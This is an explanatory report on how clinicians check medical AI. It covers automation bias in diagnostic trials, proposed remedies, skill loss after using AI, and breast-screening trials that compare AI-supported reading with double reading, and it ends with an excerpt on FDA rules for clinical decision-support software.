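A language model such as ChatGPT usually offers a diagnosis with reasons. A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning to check a diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more reliably with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened to every consultation. It showed the doctor possible diagnoses in 140 of them, chosen at random, and showed nothing in the other 120. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after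 statistical adjustment these included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones.

The assistant made many errors, none of them planted by the researchers. It also ran during the unassisted consultations, where doctors couldn't see its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same answers without its help. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion.

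| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its answer, as the right-hand column shows, so automation bias does not explain the whole 57%. Displaying the assistant's suggestion increased agreement with it by 16.5 percentage points when it was wrong (not statistically significant) and by 17.6 points when it was right. The assistant's main suggestion was right more often than wrong, so displaying it could do more good than harm overall.

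The 40% also matters for second opinions, because these doctors arrived at the wrong diagnosis without having seen it. An independent colleague would therefore sometimes confirm an AI's mistake. The risk is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because these cases were hard and the assistant worked from the doctor's own conversation. A doctor who asked only about the heart would have steered the assistant towards a heart problem.

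The benefit may also be smaller in ordinary practice. Doctors in both groups had to work without reference books or websites, and the authors' affiliations include the assistant's manufacturer. The researchers defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors had got wrong in the same study, so chance alone would make the assisted doctors look better on "hard" cases and worse on "easy" ones. This could account for some of the assistant's apparent gain of 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and apparent loss of 8 points in the easiest quarter.

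*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could consult the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

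Doctors with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three cases where one group had flawed advice was about 28 points. Neither group worked without the model, so the trial does not show how much the sound advice helped.

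Other trials compared doctors with and without AI help, with mixed results. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians who saw a model's suggestions listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% without help. Few abandoned a correct answer because of the AI. But in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so doctors can fail to use good advice as well as follow bad advice.

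### Recording one's own judgement first

This makes it harder to judge a remedy. A doctor in the Spanish study who ignored the assistant would have followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, but would also have lost the benefit of its right ones. A remedy therefore has to reduce agreement with wrong advice and also improve the doctor's accuracy across all cases, or at least not lower it.

A common proposal is that doctors should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The others answered first, using conventional resources, and could then revise their answers. In both groups the AI also compared the two analyses and commented on where they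 differed.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, as the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The researchers planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87%, so relying on it more would usually have raised a doctor's score.

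In the trial's answer-first group, the AI could see the doctor's answers, although the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who shows the AI her judgement may therefore just get her own opinion back. For an independent check, a hospital also has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI.

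A study in Milan did use wrong advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. When the AI's recommendation came first, the radiologists followed the altered ones in 36.1% of cases. When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match the altered recommendation in 33.9%. The second figure may understate the problem, because a radiologist whose first answer was wrong had no correct answer to give up. Neither study found that having radiologists read before seeing the AI's advice improved accuracy, though six readers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

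Having doctors answer first does provide a record of how the AI changes their minds. In the answer-first group of Everett and colleagues, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. A hospital could collect the same figures from its own cases if it later learned the right answers. In the trial, the practice added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions.

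### Explanations

The most promising result for explanations also comes from Milan, where radiologists in a later phase saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. They followed 17.8% of the altered recommendations when the AI came first, about half the earlier rate, and the rate at which they changed a correct answer fell to 17.2%. A heatmap can reveal a mistake by showing that the AI was reacting to the wrong part of the breast.

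But the heatmap phase always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement, although the sessions were at least a month apart. In cases where the researchers had not altered the AI's recommendation, accuracy was 86.2% without any AI and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. For cases with altered recommendations, AuntMinnieEurope reports only how often the radiologists were misled. These figures don't show how much accuracy improved on those cases, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong category can still choose another wrong one.

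Explanations do not always protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased AI. Accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and to 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pictures published by RSNA show that the software in Dratsch's experiment also had a heatmap that radiologists could switch on and off. The heatmap did not prevent the large drop in accuracy.

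Explanations may fail because they do not always show how the AI reached its answer. Sánchez notes that many are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make a doctor more confident in it. For now, explanations seem worth testing for each product, but a hospital should not assume that they make a doctor's check reliable.

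### Displayed uncertainty

Dratsch proposed showing doctors the probability of each output, so that they know when to be careful. This assumes that the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and that doctors respond sensibly to its confidence. A study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays casts doubt on the second assumption. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described it in a talk that *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises. His team's AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, but using it did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

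Combining the radiologist and the AI worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. When the AI was uncertain, its output made the radiologists perform worse, perhaps because a middling probability can make them doubt a correct judgement without giving them a better one. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. But no human would then check the cases where the AI is confident, including those it gets wrong.

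Displaying scores is little help with omission errors if the software hides low scores. In the NHS readers' study, the AI marked only areas that scored at least 10 out of 100. The reader would have seen no mark on a cancer that scored 9, just as on healthy tissue that scored zero.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, cite research in which explicit signs of uncertainty helped people adjust their trust in an AI. Better-adjusted trust should improve decisions, but Rajpurkar's results suggest that hospitals need to measure accuracy as well as trust.

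### Warnings and training

Warnings are the easiest remedy to introduce. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue for an invented disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the right answer depended on which colour was more common, so participants could do the task well without help. An AI advised them on 60 images, and its mistakes were all of the same type. They then classified 25 more on their own.

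In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but students who were told about the errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong and biased made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI still made more errors than this group.

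So a warning can reduce the harm from bad advice without eliminating it. The participants were not clinicians, who know more but face much harder judgements. Explaining automation bias also helped only partly in Skitka's flight simulations. Warnings have also failed with clinicians. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

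Training might do more than a one-line warning, but it did not fully protect doctors in the Pakistani trial. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse.

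Clinical training may protect clinicians from wrong AI advice better than lessons about AI do. Leroy and colleagues asked 21 clinicians to assess children's records for autism, sometimes with software that suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right two-thirds of the time, and trainees were never right. Only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits the mammogram and brain scan experiments. A hospital may therefore correct fewer of an AI's errors if it assigns its most junior doctors to check them.

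### Skill after months of using AI

Each of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, but a doctor may use an AI for years. If she gradually loses the ability to do the task alone, her c1 falls even if the AI and its error rate stay the same. Budzyń and colleagues reported an early sign of this in Poland in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors' four centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths on the screen.

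The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

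A loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI. Sánchez lists changes over time, seasonal variation and differences between patients as other possible causes. If the later patients were healthier, for example, they would have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The study also can't show whether any loss would last, or whether doctors had lost an ability or merely become less attentive when the AI was off.

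A randomised comparison would introduce the AI at some centres and not others, then test all the doctors without it. Vicente and Matute have done something similar on a very small scale. Their participants worked without the AI on the last 25 images. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who had used a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. This is good evidence that an AI can influence later unaided decisions, but these people picked up a bias within one session, which is different from losing a skill over months.

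Even a real loss might be worth accepting if the AI is always available. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, a similar AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss would matter most when the system is down, or when it misses a growth that only the doctor could then catch. A hospital can monitor the loss by having doctors do some cases without the AI and tracking how much they find.

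## Breast screening: AI in place of one of two radiologists

Many European breast screening programmes had two people read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) long before they had AI. They must now decide whether software can replace one of the two readers. They have unusually good evidence for this decision, including a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

### Two readers and an arbiter

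Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, so nearly all their mammograms are normal and a reader can easily miss the few cancers. A second reader improves sensitivity but doubles the workload, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with double reading.

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The programme recalls the woman for further tests only if the conference agrees that the finding is suspicious. Some NHS centres send a case to arbitration only when the two readers disagree, while others send every proposed recall, even when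 both readers support it.

Without arbitration, double reading would produce many more false alarms. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. At least one of the two original readers had flagged 8.7% of the women without cancer. New pairs of readers arbitrated the flagged cases for the study and reduced this share to 3.5%, which would have spared about 2,300 women a recall. They also decided not to recall about 56 women who had cancer or later developed it.

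In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a clinic that adopts AI has no second reader to replace and can't save work in that way. Trials that compare AI with double reading also don't measure how much AI would help a radiologist who works alone.

### The Swedish trial

The randomised trial is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI.

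In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists made all recall decisions.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations had a single reading by a radiologist. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which accounts for the 44% fall in reading work that the researchers reported.

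Sánchez reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across the whole trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%.

Some of the extra cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more is not enough to show that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines these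 results with the detection rates and with counts from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
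| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group (82 cancers, against 93 in the other group), but the trial does not show that AI would reduce interval cancers in other women. Some reports presented the difference as an effect of the AI. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that the technology "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%". Lund University's statement that there were 12% fewer correctly describes the counts.

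The trial tested non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed the test because the top of this interval is just below 1.20. However, the results are compatible with a true reduction of 35%, no change, or an increase of 18%.

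The p-value of 0.41 leads to the same conclusion. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, repeats the 12% figure but correctly calls it nonsignificant. Lund University also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes. That figure comes from even smaller counts (43 against 59), which Gommers and colleagues present only descriptively.

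At the top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, the AI group would have had about 17 more interval cancers than the group with standard double reading. The AI group needed roughly 47,000 fewer readings, so even on this pessimistic assumption, a programme that returned to double reading would need around 2,800 extra readings to prevent one interval cancer.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Based on the reported percentages, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the totals were 420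 with AI and 355 without it.

Chance may explain part of this gap of 65. The rest probably reflects cancers that were also present in the control group but that nobody had diagnosed when follow-up ended. Some of these would have appeared at a later screening, and finding them sooner could help the patient. Others might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment, a harm called overdiagnosis. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity.

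According to the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should provide better evidence. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round.

### Triage and marking together

MASAI changed two things: triage meant that one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, and the marks influenced where radiologists looked. The trial compared the combination with double reading, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The marks might have helped radiologists find many more cancers, while the loss of a second reader caused a few to be missed. Radiologists might also have looked more carefully at mammograms with a score of 10, whether or not the software had marked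 anything.

The trial's result does not rule out automation bias either. The experiments with unmarked cancers suggest that a radiologist who knows a mammogram has a low score may search it less carefully. If this happened in MASAI, the AI's benefits outweighed it.

To separate the effects of triage and marks, researchers would need four groups: standard double reading, triage alone, marks alone, and both together. The marks-alone group would be especially informative because two radiologists would read every mammogram with AI, so comparing it with the MASAI package would show what the second radiologist still adds when both groups have AI. MASAI instead compares two radiologists without AI to a package that usually has one radiologist with AI.

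### AI as an independent second reader

In a simpler arrangement, one radiologist and the AI each read the mammogram, and humans settle any disagreement. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this by having the AI and two radiologists read the same mammograms. The radiologists did not know the AI's results, so their readings were independent of the AI's. One radiologist and the AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists (*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*). The recall rate was also 4% lower (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The study did not randomise women, but it compared both arrangements on the same mammograms, so neither was tested on a group with more cancers.

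Warren and colleagues replaced the original second reader with Google's mammography AI and asked 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate cases where the AI's reading differed from the first reader's. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity 96.8% with the AI, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two human readers. Sensitivity is low because the study also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen on the original mammogram. The AI arrangement was non-inferior on both measures, within a margin of five percentage points.

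Before arbitration, either the radiologist or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the later interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two radiologists. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The human arbiters had dismissed most of these flags, so the AI's greater sensitivity made little difference to who would have been recalled.

The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. They had good reason to distrust some of these recalls, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24 cases, it had marked only the cancer. The arbiters also correctly overruled 2,307 recalls of women without cancer. Their task was difficult because more than nine in ten of the cases sent to arbitration were negative.

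This is a drawback of letting humans make the final decision. An independent AI can catch an error that a radiologist missed, but the woman benefits only if the arbiters accept its finding. Warren and colleagues suggest reducing the number of false marks, showing how confident the AI is in each mark, and letting it compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which this version could not do.

The result also shows why simulated arbitration can mislead. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated the same version of Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7%. In Warren's study, where people arbitrated, it rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies used different mammograms,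 but a simulation has to assume how people will respond to the AI, and real arbiters may be more sceptical than the simulation assumes.

Replacing the second reader with AI also creates more disagreements. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues still estimated a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading.

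### AI that reopens cases humans have passed

PRAIM, the largest study in this field, took place in Germany between 2021 and 2023 and analysed data from 461,818 women. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, but either could choose to use AI software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged mammograms as "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It gave a "safety net" alert only when a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist then saw the suspicious area and could change or keep her answer.

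The alert works like the answer-first remedy tested on doctors using language models. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

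After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These results are encouraging, but PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing. Some used the AI software for mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more suspicious cases in the comparison group.

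The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled more women with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. A test for remaining bias found an apparent effect of only 0.8% where there should have been none, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. PRAIM therefore supports MASAI's findings but is less reliable, even though it included more than four times as many women.

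PRAIM also raises a stronger concern about overdiagnosis. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, accounting for more than half of the additional cancers. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

The counts may also reflect automation bias. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists may have searched less carefully when they read a mammogram labelled "normal" in the AI software, where the median reading took 16 seconds. But the numbers are small and unadjusted, and radiologists may have chosen to read the easiest cases with AI. Even if the whole difference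 is real, it amounts to about one fewer cancer found per 10,000 mammograms classified as normal.

Other studies have used AI as a third reader, which sends suspicious mammograms to arbitration even when two radiologists have passed them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD two radiologists and an AI did better than two radiologists alone. Adding this independent check is attractive if the aim is to find more cancers, but it doesn't help a programme that is short of radiologists, because it saves no readings and adds arbitrations.

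### AI that clears mammograms with no human reader

A programme could save much more work if nobody read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to estimate the effect of clearing all of these mammograms automatically. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, almost the same as the 17.6% increase when humans read every mammogram.

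The loss is small because radiologists found only 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers (1.2%) among the tagged mammograms. This may understate what careful human readers would find, since those radiologists could see the tag. In the comparison group the share was 2.1%. A Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues produced a similar figure using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that AI triage could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Because that cut is more than half, some images would have had no human reader.

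Both results come from calculations on existing data. In MASAI, a radiologist read even the mammograms with the lowest scores, so there is no direct evidence from the trial that removing this last reader is safe. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, concludes that the evidence needed to support autonomous AI in screening does not yet exist.

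The table sets out the main results. The studies used different software and populations, so the rows don't rank the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Cancers found, compared with two humans | Human reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses one or two readers and marks images (MASAI) | Randomised trial | 6.4 v 5.0 per 1,000 | 44% less |
| AI replaces the second reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | Same women read both ways | 261 v 250 in total | One reader fewer per mammogram |
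| AI replaces the second reader (Warren and colleagues) | Old mammograms, new human arbitration | 7.8 v 7.6 per 1,000 | About 40% less time |
| Two humans, "normal" tags and alerts (PRAIM) | Observational, adjusted | 6.7 v 5.7 per 1,000 | Same number of readings |
| No human reads "normal" mammograms (PRAIM data) | Calculation | 16.7% more | 56.7% less |

### What screening bodies recommend

Some official advice predates the best evidence. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* now have a section on AI. The group that writes the guidelines met in July 2023 to decide on its new AI recommendations, according to the Commission's *Working groups*. The first MASAI results appeared the following month, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026.

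Italy has since adapted the European recommendations on AI. Its new guidelines suggest using AI to decide whether a mammogram needs one radiologist or two, as in MASAI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* describes this as the first such advice in Europe. If so, Italy has gone further than the guidelines it adapted. The newspaper attributes the change to the shortage of doctors and the resulting waiting lists.

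Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started using AI in breast screening, and Denmark's Capital Region also uses it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and reading workload fell by 33.5%. These figures compare periods before and after AI was introduced, so differences in the women screened or in other practices could explain part of the improvement.

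Britain is keeping two human readers as its standard while it gathers more evidence. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, had identified several gaps in the evidence. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* says a Scottish study, GEMINI, has helped to fill some of them. A much larger trial, EDITH, started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will invite nearly 700,000 women. Zhang's report for the Xinhua news agency, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), says the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the present system.

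EDITH will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arrangements, which its entry in a trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes:

- Two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One expert reads it and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- The AI reads first and assigns low-risk mammograms to one expert and high-risk ones to two. The experts know the AI's verdict, and mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration.

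The trial can therefore compare both replacement and triage with double reading in the same health service. Under its protocol, at least one human will read every mammogram and at least two will make final decisions about cancer detection. The two-person rule seems to apply to recalls, because one expert and the AI can together clear a low-risk mammogram. A recall would then need agreement from more people than a clearance, although a wrong clearance is usually the more dangerous mistake.

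### Waiting or adopting now

The argument for waiting is strongest where a programme differs from Sweden's. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown increased detection. It also found that the accuracy of AI on its own varied widely between studies. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.89, but accuracy in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

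A difference in X-ray equipment may affect the AI's accuracy. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system but make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. In Warren's study, sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two humans, though this estimate is based on only 35 women with cancer. When the NHS ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the researchers had to adjust its threshold for flagging a mammogram.

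Sweden also invites most women every 18 to 24 months, whereas England invites them every three years. A cancer missed in England has longer to grow before the next mammogram, so MASAI's reassuring result on interval cancers may not hold there. No trial has yet shown whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

The first argument for adoption is the shortage of readers. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs and that the shortfall could reach 40% by 2028. A programme that requires two human readers may have to delay readings or take radiologists away from patients who already have symptoms. Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), argued that the results could justify using AI to relieve this pressure and shorten waiting times. Eisemann and colleagues go further and call for "urgent efforts" to put AI into screening guidelines, though their affiliations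 include Vara, which makes the software they studied.

Waiting could also leave cancers undetected. EDITH's researchers would regard one additional cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and the MASAI trial found 1.4 more per 1,000. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so one more per 1,000 would mean about 2,100 more cancers found each year. Some of those would be overdiagnosed, and others would have been found at the next screening without much harm from the delay, so fewer women would benefit, though how many is unknown.

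For a programme that resembles Sweden's, the case for adopting MASAI's arrangement now seems stronger. It keeps a human reader for every mammogram, and returning to double reading would take thousands of readings to prevent one interval cancer, even on pessimistic assumptions. The programme should still check the software on its own machines and track interval cancers. Britain has better reasons to wait, and its trial, EDITH, will give AI-assisted reading to about two-thirds of participants. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH plans to enrol women until November 2028 and then needs more than three years of follow-up to count interval cancers, so Britain is unlikely to have a result equivalent to MASAI's final one before the end of 2031.

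## US and professional guidance on clinical software: can the doctor check the reasoning?

American law excludes some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One of the conditions is that the doctor can check the reasoning behind the software's advice. The law does not set how many people must review that advice, whereas breast screening programmes set the number of readers for mammograms.

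### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. The maker of a device may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) restates:

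1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
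4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The first condition excludes most of the AI described so far from the exemption. DERM and the mammography systems analyse images, so they would be devices under American law no matter how well their output was explained. The exemption matters for software that works from the written record. For example, a program that reads a radiologist's report on a scan and lists options for follow-up may not be a device.

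The word "independently" in the fourth condition can be misleading. The doctor sees the recommendation before looking at what supports it, so the check is not blind.

### What the doctor has to be shown

To help makers meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that they tell the professional what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and that the output show anything unusual about the individual case, such as missing data. A maker can use another method if it also lets the professional review the basis of the advice.

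The FDA's examples show how much information a doctor may need to check a program's reasoning. One acceptable program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match her patient. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, also includes an unacceptable program that ranks depression treatments in the same way but doesn't let the doctor see the full reports or tell which studies resemble her patient.

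A program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written report, also fails. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the doctor gets no clear account of which information the program used, which variables influenced its suggestions, or whether the developers tested it on separate data. Despite the large training set, she can't judge whether the results apply to her patient.

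In the acceptable examples, the FDA says the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies or guidelines. The FDA does not say how much time is sufficient, or ask the maker to measure it.

### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

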